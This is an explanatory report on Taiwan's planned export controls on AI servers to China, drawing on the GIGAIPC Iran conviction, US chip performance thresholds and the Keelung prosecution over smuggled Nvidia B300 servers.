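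The trade agency (貿易署) flow chart *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024) shows how ordinary and doubtful permit applications are handled differently. An ordinary application takes three working days. If the buyer is on the entity list or otherwise raises doubts, the agency consults other authorities. The authority responsible for the product has ten working days to judge whether it suits the declared use, and Taiwan's missions abroad or other agencies have fifteen to check the buyer. The trade agency also considers the opinion of an American counterpart before an inter-agency meeting, which can take another ten days. A disputed case goes to a senior policy group for up to fifteen more.

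These outcomes depend on the ministry both controlling the server and widening the restricted area. If it only controlled the server, an unlicensed sale to the internet company would bring the same administrative penalties as a sale to Huawei does now.

### A conviction over computers for Iran

Taiwan has already used Article 27 to convict exporters of goods other than AI chips. On 14 January 2025, the Taiwan High Court upheld the conviction of GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte, over computers meant for Iran. Tom's Hardware wrote in June that the change would let Taiwan prosecute smuggling as a criminal offence "for the first time", which is true of AI chips sent to China but not of all exports.

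In December 2018, a GIGAIPC sales manager took over an order placed by a company in Isfahan, Iran. The first attempt to ship it failed because the airline would not carry the batteries. On the second attempt, a customs officer noticed that some goods declared as indicator panels were panel computers, which are flat screens with a built-in computer. These were on Taiwan's special list for Iran and needed a permit, so GIGAIPC withdrew the shipment.

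The manager then arranged a new order with the Iranian buyer and the buyer's freight agent in Hong Kong. The order named a logistics company in Hong Kong as the recipient. Hong Kong was not a restricted area, and customs released the goods. The agent planned to combine them with other cargo and send everything on to Iran.

The courts fined GIGAIPC NT$500,000, about US$15,000. The maximum at the time of the offence was NT$1.5 million, which the legislature doubled a year later. Prosecutors appealed for the maximum, arguing that the company had tried to hide what happened and that even NT$1.5 million was trivial for a business of its size. The High Court kept the lower fine. It criticised the company's conduct after the offence, but noted that the shipment was small and that GIGAIPC had bought the computers from another manufacturer. The same court ruled on the manager's case in a separate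 judgment, which is final.

GIGAIPC's lawyers raised several objections that a defendant in an AI server case might also use. One was that the computers had only been shown to reach Hong Kong, so nobody had exported them "to" Iran. The court replied that the Chinese verb in Article 27, 輸往, describes the direction of a shipment and does not require it to arrive. It also reasoned that customs clearance is the government's last chance to stop an export, so a rule that applied only after arrival would make little sense. This interpretation makes prosecution easier when goods disappear abroad. In July 2026 the legislature's legal research bureau argued for earlier checks to stop such detours, according to the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times.

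The lawyers also said a ministry should not be able to define a crime by notice. Taiwan's Constitutional Court struck down part of an anti-smuggling law in 2010 because the law stated no purpose and left the choice of prohibited goods entirely to the cabinet. The High Court found the Foreign Trade Act more specific. Article 13 states the aims of the controls, limits them to strategic high-tech goods and refers to restricted areas, so exporters can foresee what kinds of shipment might be criminal.

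That reasoning supports Kung's plan to act by notice, but the plan could still be challenged. The judges said people could expect the controls to cover weapons, or goods connected with making or operating them. A defence lawyer could argue that a commercial AI server has no such connection. Prosecutors would probably answer that AI has military uses, and that the court also expected Taiwan to adjust the lists in line with international agreements. They could add that the court had accepted a list containing ordinary panel computers. The ruling does not bind the Constitutional Court, which could disagree.

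### What prosecutors must prove about intent

Article 27 does not mention negligence, so an employee who sends controlled goods to a restricted area by mistake does not commit the crime. Prosecutors must show that the person knew the goods were controlled and meant to send them to the restricted area without permission.

Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, a person also acts intentionally if they foresee that an offence may occur and accept it. An exporter who strongly suspects that a buyer in Japan will forward servers to China, and decides to sell anyway, could therefore be guilty without knowing the final address. Carelessness, such as failing to notice suspicious details, is not enough.

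The GIGAIPC case shows that criminal liability can depend on when a person learned that the goods were controlled. During the first two export attempts, the manager thought the panel computers needed no permit, partly because the freight company had given her the wrong customs code. The trade agency later declined to punish her employer for the second attempt, calling it a minor first violation. But customs identified the goods as controlled on 18 December, colleagues told her, and the court convicted her employer over what happened after that.

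Much of the evidence came from her messages. In a group chat, she explained that sending the goods straight from customs to Hong Kong would leave a record connecting them with Iran, so she wanted them returned to the company first. The freight agent openly discussed sending them to Iran with other cargo. After investigators got involved, the manager told friends that the shipment had gone through Hong Kong to Iran. She admitted the offence in court, but GIGAIPC's lawyers continued to argue that she had not known enough to be guilty.

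For AI servers, prosecutors might find it much easier to prove that an exporter knew the goods were controlled than that the exporter knew where they were going. If the ministry publishes a clear performance threshold, an experienced server trader will struggle to claim not to have known that a B300 was covered. But without messages as frank as those in the GIGAIPC case, prosecutors would have to show knowledge of the destination through evidence such as payments, false addresses or a buyer with no data centre.

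Prosecutors could not use the new rule against shipments that left before it took effect, because Taiwanese law does not allow retroactive criminal liability. Anyone who sent AI servers to China before then can face prosecution only under laws already in force at the time, such as those against forgery.

The High Court applied a different test to companies, holding that an employer is not automatically guilty when an employee breaks Article 27 but can be guilty through its own negligence. GIGAIPC could not show that it had trained staff in export rules or checked their work effectively. The manager could approve orders of up to 100 units alone, and her superior usually signed the papers after the goods had gone. Nobody stopped her when an order for Iran that customs had blocked reappeared with a buyer in Hong Kong. The court said a company with a working system of training, checks and discipline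 can escape a criminal fine even if an employee gets around that system.

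## From a blacklist of companies to a list of goods

Taiwan already restricts the sale of AI servers to some Chinese buyers through its entity list, a blacklist of more than 11,000 companies, organisations and people. An exporter needs a permit to sell a B300 server to Huawei, which is on the list, but probably not to sell the same server to a Chinese company that isn't. Under Kung's plan, exporters would need a permit to sell certain servers to anyone in China. Nothing he said suggests that the entity list would disappear, so exporters would have to check both the buyer and the server.

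### How the entity list works

The International Trade Administration decides who goes on the list under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act. It regularly meets other ministries to review the names, according to its press release (國際貿易署, 2026, in Chinese). It relies mainly on the sanctions and control lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, so Taiwan tends to add a company after the UN or another country has already listed it. The list also extends well beyond the chip industry and includes the Taliban and al-Qaeda, according to AP's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025).

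An exporter must obtain a permit for strategic high-tech commodities before shipping to a listed buyer, and customs will not release the goods without one. The requirement also covers goods not on Taiwan's technical lists. *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* (2025), an opinion article in The Diplomat, points out that almost any sale to Huawei might now need a permit, including sales of printed circuit boards, optical lenses and USB drives. A permit is also required if the buyer is not listed but the final user is.

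Listed goods can still be exported if the agency grants a permit. An exporter that ships them without one faces an administrative penalty, or a criminal penalty if the destination is a restricted area for those goods.

### Huawei, SMIC and the updates since

In June 2025 the agency added 601 names from countries including Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and China, which brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The additions included Huawei, which designs AI chips as well as phones and network equipment, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The ministry described the update as routine.

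Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in 2025, six years after the United States put Huawei on its Entity List and five years after it added SMIC. By then there was little trade left for Taiwan's listing to stop. A wider US rule had forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer, in 2020. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reported that Taiwanese technology companies expected little effect because they had already reduced their business with both firms.

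The listing did change who was responsible. The Diplomat argues that TSMC chips reaching Huawei would have been a matter between the company and American regulators before June 2025, but would also have been a failure of Taiwanese enforcement afterwards. Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim acknowledged in July 2025 that talks with businesses about the curbs had been "very challenging", according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Aims to Ensure Its Security With Tech Export Controls* (2025). She said the two sides generally agreed that Taiwanese technology should not be used against Taiwan's security.

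The agency added 279 names in September 2025 and 213 in December, and updated the list again in April 2026. On 9 June 2026 it added 265 and removed 13, and put the total at more than 11,480. The new names came from Iran, Russia, Mexico, Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates, among other places. They included suppliers to Iran's drone and aerospace industries, North Korean financial and technology organisations under US sanctions, and companies in China and Hong Kong suspected of helping others evade sanctions, according to *經部新增265實體管制 鎖定伊朗無人機、北韓金流網絡、中港轉運網絡* (林, 2026).

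The update had little to do with the plan for AI chips, though it came out on the day Bloomberg first reported that plan, and TechNews, a Taiwanese technology site, covered the two together. The agency had already settled the names at an interministerial meeting. In its press release, it gave weapons proliferation and international sanctions as the reasons and did not mention AI chips or servers.

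### Why a list of names is easy to escape

A trader can register a new company in days, while Taiwan has recently updated its list every two to four months. Until the next update, a search for the new company's name finds nothing, even if its owners also run a company on the list. The exporter can look up shareholders and directors, but a front company may have hired people to fill those roles who have no visible connection to the real buyer.

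Intermediaries create a similar problem even for exporters that check carefully. In late 2024 the research company TechInsights found that chips TSMC had made for a Chinese firm, Sophgo, seemed to have ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC told the US authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo, which Washington blacklisted in January 2025. Huawei was not yet on Taiwan's list, but even if it had been, the order would still have been in Sophgo's name. The Diplomat reasons that if a company with TSMC's resources could miss this, smaller Taiwanese exporters would find it even harder to detect.

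Sellers sometimes don't learn who the final user is. A distributor may buy servers for stock and resell them later, or a data-centre operator may house them for a customer it does not name. Taiwan's rule covers listed final users, but exporters can apply the rule only if they know or suspect who the final user is.

The United States has the same difficulty. On 23 November 2026 it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, with immediate effect, over concerns about the diversion of advanced chips. Three of the companies had "Megaspeed" in their names, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). American officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre business based in Singapore, since at least October 2025, more than a year before exporters could find it on the list.

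Washington had already broadened its restrictions in September 2025 to cover any company at least half owned by listed ones, which in effect added more than 20,000 companies, according to The Wire China (2025). The rule covered subsidiaries but not front companies whose owners had no formal link to the actual buyer, and exporters had to trace ownership themselves. Washington suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

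### What changes when the list covers goods

With AI servers on the controlled-goods list, an exporter would first identify the chips in a server and compare their performance with the ministry's limits. If the server was covered, the exporter would need a permit to send it to China, even if the buyer was a new company in Shenzhen that was not on the blacklist. A permit would also be required if the buyer was a university or an online shop with no connection to Huawei, though the exporter could cite that as a reason to grant it.

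The new rule would also be easier to check at the port. A customs officer can open a crate and read the chips' model numbers, but cannot tell from the contents who owns the buyer. To avoid the permit, a smuggler would have to lie about what the goods were or where they were going. Lies about the destination would remain a serious problem, because a server that will be sent on from Japan to China looks the same as one that will stay in Japan. The Keelung case centers on false claims of this kind about end users.

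This works only if both the goods and the destination are on the ministry's lists. In March 2026 the Taipei Times quoted a critic of the ministry named Lai, no relation to the president, who wanted the government to make China a restricted area for strategic high-tech commodities in general. Lai blamed the present gap on the ministry relaxing the rules under former president Ma Ying-jeou. His proposal alone would not cover a B300 server sold to an unlisted company, because the server does not seem to be on the technical lists, but it could make it a crime to sell Huawei USB drives without a permit.

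Goods lists become outdated too. Taiwan follows the Wassenaar Arrangement without being a member. Modern Diplomacy's *Taiwan Ramps Up Tech Export Controls as Security Pressures Mount* (2025) describes this as voluntary alignment to keep the trust of Western partners, in a report on a plan to add quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment to Taiwan's export controls. In March 2025 the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, concluded that Wassenaar and similar decades-old agreements were hard to amend and could not keep pace with technology. It noted that Japan and the Netherlands had responded with national rules, and urged Taiwan to do the same and review its lists regularly.

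The American study *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reached a compatible conclusion about US allies in general. It found that allies often have no equivalent of the US Entity List or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, but most can control some advanced chips that the international agreements leave out. Taiwan has its own entity list and, according to its trade agency, can extend its goods list by notice.

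### How to define a controlled chip

A list of model names would share some of the weaknesses of a list of companies, because a manufacturer could rename a product or release a slightly different one. The US rules are therefore based on measurements of the chip, and the anonymous source quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026) said Taiwan would probably do the same.

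Total processing performance, the main US measure, is a chip's theoretical maximum speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. Data sheets often list a higher speed for grids with many zeros, but the formula doesn't use that figure. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the calculation has to be repeated for each bit length, and the highest result counts.

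A B300 in a standard eight-chip server can perform about 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and about 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers:

- 4-bit: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000
- 8-bit: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

Its score is therefore about 54,000, more than eleven times the main US limit of 4,800. The server falls under the US rules because it contains such a chip, so the scores of all eight chips don't need to be added up.

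The B300's two pieces of silicon have a combined area of roughly 1,600 square millimetres, so its performance density, the second US measure, is about 34. If Nvidia could divide the same circuits among twelve small chips and sell them separately, each would score 4,500, just below the main limit. But each would still have a density of 34, and the US rules also cover chips that score at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more. Nvidia would have to divide the B300 into 34 pieces to get below 1,600, and linking that many chips together would lose much of their speed.

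Manufacturers can still design a chip to fit under the limits. Nvidia's H20, made for China, scored about 2,370 with a density of 2.9. A lower tier of the US rules started at 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with smaller scores, so the H20 fell below both thresholds. But its memory was very fast, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users. Washington later required licences for it because of its memory and the speed of its connections. If Taiwan limits only processing power, it could leave the same gap.

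### The South African precedent

Taiwan has controlled chip exports to entire countries before. It restricted exports of chips and other high-tech goods to Russia and Belarus in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. On 23 September 2025 the trade agency said that most chips sold to South Africa would need advance approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025). The requirement depended on the type of chip and the destination, so it would have applied equally to a South African carmaker and a government laboratory.

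Taiwan imposed the controls because of a diplomatic dispute. South Africa, which has close ties with China, wanted to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and move it from the capital, Pretoria, to Johannesburg. The agency said South Africa's actions had "undermined our national and public security". According to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Weaponizes Chip Sector to Deter China on World Stage* (2025), this was the first time Taiwan had unilaterally imposed chip controls on a country.

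Two days later, after South Africa asked for talks, Taiwan dropped the measure, which Beijing had criticised. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said soon afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use semiconductors as a weapon but would have to respond if others harmed its interests, The Straits Times reported.

The episode shows that the agency can draw up controls on a class of goods for one country and announce them quickly. The policy lasted only two days, so it provides almost no evidence of whether exporters and officials could cope with the permits. A requirement covering most chips might have been manageable for a distant market, but it is a poor model for China because chips are among Taiwan's largest exports there. A list aimed at AI servers would have to be much narrower.

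Taiwan's export controls on South Africa were a bargaining tool that it could withdraw once talks began. Kung has presented the controls on AI hardware as a lasting security measure and linked them to commitments to the United States, so a later government would find them harder to reverse.

### Whether Taiwan should copy the American blacklist

In August 2026, Wang Tsai-yi, a researcher at the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, a Taiwanese think tank, proposed that Taiwan review the entities Washington listed before 2022 and add to its own list those whose omission leaves gaps in its controls (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*, 2026). Wang argued against automatically adopting every American designation. The government could do this review without changing the law.

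Taiwan can easily miss older American listings because it updates its own list in response to new sanctions, and nobody is obliged to reconsider a company that Washington named years ago. Wang's example of a gap is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker. The United States blacklisted it in 2018 and accused it of stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron with the help of UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, but an American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. Taiwan could still have good security reasons to list the company, but it would need to look at the evidence and decide for itself, as Wang recommends.

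Taiwanese exporters already have to check the US list when their goods contain enough American technology. If Taiwan copied the whole list, they would no longer have to compare two sets of names. Copying it would also remove the delay that let Huawei stay off Taiwan's list for six years.

The US blacklist applies only to goods that fall under American export rules, and for some companies only to certain goods. Taiwan's covers practically anything an exporter might sell to a listed company. If Taiwan copied every name from the US list without narrowing the range of goods covered, it would have stricter controls than the United States on many ordinary products.

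Taiwan would also adopt American mistakes and policy changes. The Wire China describes a Singaporean company that was "in limbo" on the US list when its lawyer, Doug Jacobson, appealed to senior officials at the start of the first Trump presidency. If Taiwan had copied that listing, the company would have needed to win a second appeal in Taipei. If Taiwan had copied the American ownership rule in October 2025, it would have had to decide a month later whether to follow the US in suspending it under a truce to which Taiwan was not a party.

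These objections are weaker for performance limits. Taiwanese manufacturers of AI servers already have to calculate their products' scores to comply with US rules. If Taiwan used the same formula and limits, they could reuse those results, whereas a different measure would require them to test every product twice. Taiwan therefore has a reasonable case for copying the American definition of a controlled chip while choosing the companies on its entity list independently.

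### The costs of a broad list

A wider definition covers more ordinary goods. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300 on the main US measure, above the limit of 4,800, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. Taiwanese companies such as Asus, MSI and Gigabyte build such cards. If Taiwan copied the US limit without an exemption, these companies would need permits to send their fastest gaming cards to Chinese shops. More products would need permits over time as better chips reached cheaper products and the limit stayed the same.

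Exporters would also have to do more work before each sale. The same server model can ship with different accelerators or none, so an exporter may not be able to tell from the model name on an order whether the server needs a permit. According to *貿易署推動ICP制度 工研院協助企業強化出口管制與供應鏈合規能力* (羅, 2026), many Taiwanese companies have relied on a few employees who know the export rules. Decisions made this way become less reliable when the rules change, one of those employees leaves or the company enters a new market.

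Delays are harder to predict. Consultations about a doubtful buyer can take weeks, and the trade agency would have to judge many Chinese customers it had never needed to examine. Industry sources told Taiwan's *United Daily News* in June that the controls would inevitably raise compliance costs. *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeated the remark. The newspaper has an interest in making the policy look harmful, but the prediction is plausible.

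One reply is that exporters already bear most of these costs. They need an American licence to send a B300 server to China, so a company that complies has already classified the product and probably turned down the sale. For that company, a narrow Taiwanese list would mainly add paperwork to the few exports that Washington approved. Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC supports this argument, since it came years after American restrictions and Taiwanese firms saw little effect. The argument would not hold if Taiwan's list went further than the American one.

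The trade agency has also hired the Industrial Technology Research Institute to help companies set up internal systems for screening transactions, training staff and auditing exports. Four companies passed the agency's review between January and late July 2026, 羅 reported. They included a chip-testing firm and a chip designer, but none of the big server makers. At that pace the programme could not prepare the whole industry for a new list, though larger exporters may already have their own systems.

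Taiwanese companies disagree about export controls. An expert who advised the Control Yuan said that companies dependent on the Chinese market opposed them, while those competing with Chinese technology companies wanted stronger protection. The government had twice failed to pass a law on sensitive technology because the drafts were too broad and businesses objected. The expert recommended defining the protected technologies more concretely to reduce opposition and make a law easier to pass.

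## The Keelung case: 130 servers and the charges available

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over a scheme that allegedly sent 74 AI servers with Nvidia B300 chips to China. They charged nobody with exporting the servers because, as 商傳媒 pointed out, Taiwanese law did not directly forbid it. The main charges are breach of trust and forgery, which concern the lies the defendants allegedly told to get the servers. News outlets had reported no verdict by early December.

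### From a drugs case to an indictment

The coast guard found the scheme while following up a drugs case, according to 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026). On 20 May its Keelung investigators caught technology traders who were allegedly smuggling servers made by the American company Super Micro. The next day prosecutors said they were seeking to detain three people, whom they accused of making false declarations to ship servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026).

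On 29 June investigators searched Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei, its distributor Albatron, and Chief Telecom, which rents out data-centre space. 王 (2026) reported in *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* that investigators questioned six people and that prosecutors asked a judge early the next morning to detain three. In late July the authorities detained a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and barred him from outside contact. The Taiwanese outlet 上報 reported that seven people were in custody.

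Prosecutors filed the indictment on 24 August. They have not caught the man who ran Flying Tiger Technology, the company that bought the servers.

In November foreign media reported that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese officials for help over the case. Keelung prosecutors told 三立新聞網 that they knew nothing about it.

### How the servers allegedly left Taiwan

Nvidia and Super Micro restrict who can buy B300 servers. A buyer must be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the end user and intended use, and agree not to resell the machines. For orders of eight or more, staff from the two companies must also inspect the site where the customer plans to install them.

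Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger began preparing to get around these rules in February 2025. It took control of a company in Japan to make the servers harder to trace and got onto the whitelist, according to 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*. It then found a buyer, and in July the group agreed on a plan to export the servers. Super Micro was told that all 130 would stay in Taiwan, in space rented from Chief Telecom.

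Chief Telecom's data centre did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 of these servers, and prosecutors say the defendants knew it. The Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, allegedly took "unsuspecting" colleagues on an inspection with one of the Super Micro defendants. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reports that the two concealed how little space Flying Tiger had leased. Chang then allegedly emailed senior people at Nvidia, saying the checks were complete and asking them to approve the order. Prosecutors also accuse him of hiding that Flying Tiger was short of money and that a Chinese company was paying.

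Super Micro delivered the servers in three stages. After the first two arrived, the original buyer could not pay, so Albatron's chief executive, Lu, allegedly found a Chinese buyer. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes another Chinese buyer for the second delivery, of 64 servers. A sales manager at Super Micro told the head of a trading company about the machines, who passed the buyer's details to Lu. The sales manager also allegedly told Lin, a colleague handling the order, that he knew about the sales to China. According to 王, Lin agreed to give the manager a share of the profits to avoid exposure.

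The third delivery was another 64 servers, of which only eight left Taiwan. The prosecutors' figures for the routes add up to the 130 that Super Micro agreed to sell:

| Route | Servers | Delivery | Alleged outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | First and second | Reached China |
| Directly to China | 16 | First and second | Reached China |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | Third | Reached China |
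| To a company in Japan | 56 | Third | Stopped in Taiwan |

Some reports say the last 56 servers were going to China, while Taipei Times (2026) says they were going to a company in Japan. Both could be right, since the previous eight went to China through Japan. Customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the shipment.

If each server held the standard eight chips, 592 B300s reached China. That is a tiny fraction of the number of H200s awaiting lawful shipment from Hong Kong, but prosecutors say the fugitive head of Flying Tiger made more than US$21.2 million, or about US$287,000 per server. TNW reports that B300 servers have sold in China for around US$1 million each, nearly double the American price.

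### Eight defendants or nine

Focus Taiwan reported eight defendants and the Associated Press nine because one of the nine is not accused over the servers. The eight whom prosecutors charged over the server scheme are:

- Chang, the Nvidia manager
- Lin and Wang, the two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch
- Lu, the chief executive of Albatron
- Tsai, a project manager at Chief Telecom
- Yu, the head of a customs-clearance company
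- another Wang, the head of the trading company
- Chen, the president of Flying Tiger

The ninth is Ho, the head of Quintai Electronics and a friend of Lin. Prosecutors say Ho issued four false invoices to hide payments from the scheme, which took about NT$39 million out of Albatron. They charged Lin and Lu over this money too, but both were already among the eight. The fugitive, also surnamed Chen, is in neither total because prosecutors had not indicted him.

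Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities "to help them resolve the allegations as quickly as possible". Super Micro told the Associated Press that the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. It has dismissed both and says it is not under investigation, 商傳媒 reported. Super Micro's cooperation may explain how investigators reached its staff, but not the first arrests if those came from a drugs case.

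Prosecutors said both companies had "rigorous internal control procedures" and that the defendants knew this. That helps the companies' reputations and supports the case against the employees, since prosecutors need to show that the employees broke company rules.

### The offences prosecutors used

Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, a person who manages someone else's affairs commits breach of trust if they violate their duties for unlawful gain or to cause harm, and the other party suffers a loss as a result. Chang and the two Super Micro managers allegedly betrayed their employers. People outside those companies can also be guilty if they knowingly take part. The maximum sentence is five years.

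Forging a private document also carries up to five years in prison. Forgery generally means producing a document in someone else's name, so a false statement signed in one's own name is not usually forgery. A false entry in a business record is a separate offence with a three-year maximum. News reports mention false end-user documents, an invented lease and fake customs papers, but do not specify which offence applies to each.

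Unlike a charge of illegal export, breach of trust requires prosecutors to prove that the defendants harmed the companies they worked for. This is a weakness in the case, because Super Micro sold its servers and presumably received the money. Prosecutors said in their statement that the scheme increased companies' compliance costs and damaged Taiwan's image. The compliance costs are a loss to the companies, but the damage to Taiwan's image does little to prove breach of trust because it harms the country rather than an employer. A defence lawyer could argue that the employees broke company policy without costing their employer anything. The law also covers harm to interests other than property, so prosecutors may answer that the companies lost control over who received their most sensitive products.

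Prosecutors charged Ho, Lin and Lu with aggravated breach of trust over Albatron's money, the charge with the heaviest penalty in the case. Under the Securities and Exchange Act, it carries three to ten years in prison when a public company loses at least NT$5 million. But prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with Ho and Lu, who had confessed and cooperated.

Prosecutors requested five-year sentences for Chang and three others, the maximum for the offences charged over the servers. They called Chang the key figure in releasing the servers and said he had tried to avoid responsibility. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* says prosecutors requested up to six years and lists illegal exports among the charges. The six-year figure may include the Albatron charges, but the Central News Agency and the Associated Press both report five. The more detailed accounts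 of the indictment do not mention an export offence.

### What a new offence would add

If Kung's plan had been in force, prosecutors could have charged the export directly. They would have had to prove a knowing, unlicensed export to China, but not a forgery or a loss to an employer.

At present, criminal liability depends heavily on the manufacturers' own rules. Flying Tiger had to lie because Nvidia and Super Micro wanted to know where the servers would go. If a less careful manufacturer had sold the same machines without asking, prosecutors might have found no false statement and no employee who had broken a duty. The planned offence would apply to both sales.

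Adding an export charge would not clearly lead to longer sentences. The maximum for an unlicensed export to a restricted area is five years, the same as for breach of trust or forgery. When one act breaks several criminal provisions, Taiwanese courts sentence under the most severe of them. The maximum would therefore stay at five years if a judge treated the false papers and the export as a single act, but the combined sentence could exceed that if the judge treated them as separate acts.

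The consequences for companies would change more. The current charges apply to individuals and treat Nvidia and Super Micro as victims of their own staff. After a conviction for illegal export, the employer could also be fined and the exporter could lose its right to trade, at least temporarily. Nvidia could point to its whitelist and inspections to avoid a fine under the test in the GIGAIPC case, but prosecutors might ask why it accepted one manager's word that a data centre could hold 130 servers.

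### The planned rule, route by route

Kung's plan cannot apply retroactively to these shipments, but they are a good test of how it would have worked if the ministry had already put B300 servers on the controlled-goods list and made mainland China a restricted area for them.

The export of the 16 servers that went directly to China would be the simplest to prosecute. Exporting them without a permit would be a crime, regardless of who bought them or what Flying Tiger had told Super Micro. If the customs declaration named China, prosecutors would have written evidence of the destination.

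The offence would also cover the 50 servers sent through Indonesia if the exporter meant them to continue to China, just as it covered GIGAIPC's computers, which went to Hong Kong on their way to Iran. Prosecutors say that Lu had found Chinese buyers and that Chang knew a Chinese company was paying. If proved, these facts would be strong evidence of intent.

The export offence would be harder to prove against people with smaller roles. A data-centre employee who helps to fake a lease knows that the servers will not stay in the building, but may not know whether they are going to Jakarta or Shanghai. Taking part in the deception may be enough for a conviction under the existing charges. For the export offence, prosecutors would have to show that the employee at least foresaw that the servers might go to China and accepted that possibility. A customs agent who filled in forms for Indonesia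 on a client's instructions could also claim not to have foreseen this.

If an Indonesian company had bought the servers for its own use and resold them later, the Taiwanese exporter would not be guilty. Taiwan could not easily prosecute the reseller either. Apart from certain listed offences, its Criminal Code generally covers its citizens' crimes abroad only if the minimum sentence is at least three years, and this offence has no minimum.

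If the ministry required a permit for every destination, the trade agency could fine an exporter for sending servers to Indonesia without a permit, even if nobody could prove that the servers were bound for China. A smuggler who obtained a permit for Indonesia by naming a false end user might argue in court that the export was not "without permission". Prosecutors could reply that permission to sell to an Indonesian user does not cover a sale to China.

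For the eight servers that went through Japan and Hong Kong, prosecutors might find it easier to prove what the exporter knew. They say the defendants controlled the company in Japan. An exporter who controls the buyer can hardly claim that the buyer deceived them about where the goods were going.

If prosecutors could show that the servers were meant for customers on the mainland, as they allege, the offence would apply even if Hong Kong was not a restricted area. If they could prove only that the servers reached Hong Kong, they would probably need the ministry's notice to include it.

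The new offence might not cover the 56 servers that customs stopped. Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes attempts only where the law expressly provides for it, and Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act does not mention them. A court might decide that servers still in a Taiwanese port had not been exported. The GIGAIPC ruling does not settle this, because those computers had left Taiwan. Even under the planned rules, prosecutors would therefore still need the older offences when customs stops a shipment, because someone can complete a forgery before any goods move, and attempted breach of trust is itself a crime.

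### Penalties or earlier checks

The legislature's Legal Bureau, which advises Taiwanese lawmakers, discussed the Keelung case in a July 2026 study. It recommended applying controls on strategic high-tech commodities earlier, with a system for managing transactions before they take place. The aim was to prevent exporters from sending goods through third countries, according to the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times.

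It is doubtful that a new penalty alone would have stopped these shipments. The defendants already risked five years in prison for the offences charged. The man who allegedly made the most money has so far avoided arrest, and a higher maximum sentence would not affect him unless the authorities find him. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. In this case, at least 66 servers had allegedly left Taiwan before a drug investigation exposed the scheme.

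A clear export offence could still deter some of the people whose help a smuggler needs. An employee at a freight company or data centre may regard a false form as a minor favour to a client, but that would be harder if the government had announced that sending these servers to China was a crime. Companies could also supervise their staff more closely if they risked losing the right to trade. The Keelung case offers no direct evidence of either effect.

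Nvidia's and Super Micro's earlier checks failed, and prosecutors say the employees responsible for those checks helped to defeat them. A government system that relied on the same employees' reports would probably have failed too.

An independent inspector would have had a better chance, because some of the alleged lies were easy to test. An eight-chip B300 server uses around 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need about 1.8 megawatts, plus power for cooling. The inspector could have asked Chief Telecom's management, rather than the project manager involved in the deal, how much power and space Flying Tiger had rented. Bank records might also have shown that the buyer could not afford the order.

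An export permit rule would not have applied to Super Micro's sale because, on paper, the servers were for use in Taiwan. The exporter would have needed a permit only when the servers were about to leave Taiwan. To check the original sale, the government would need powers over large domestic purchases of AI servers as well as exports. That would probably require new legislation, and honest buyers would face extra paperwork and delays.

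A single check before the sale could also have missed the Chinese buyers, since Lu allegedly introduced the first of them after Super Micro had delivered two servers. Because the deliveries were staged, Super Micro could have sent someone other than the original inspectors to check whether the first 66 servers were running at Chief Telecom before it released the last 64. If prosecutors are right about the routes, the first 66 were never going to stay there, and a visit could have stopped the third delivery before the eight servers left for Japan.

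## Two other prosecutions: chips sent to Hong Kong and Super Micro servers in the United States

The Keelung prosecutors had no export offence to charge, and AI servers do not seem to be on Taiwan's controlled-goods list. In October 2026 prosecutors in New Taipei indicted ten people over chips that were on the list, but the reported charges again include no export offence. The United States can prosecute the export itself, and is doing so in New York against a co-founder of Super Micro and two Taiwanese men, though one of them apparently remains at large.

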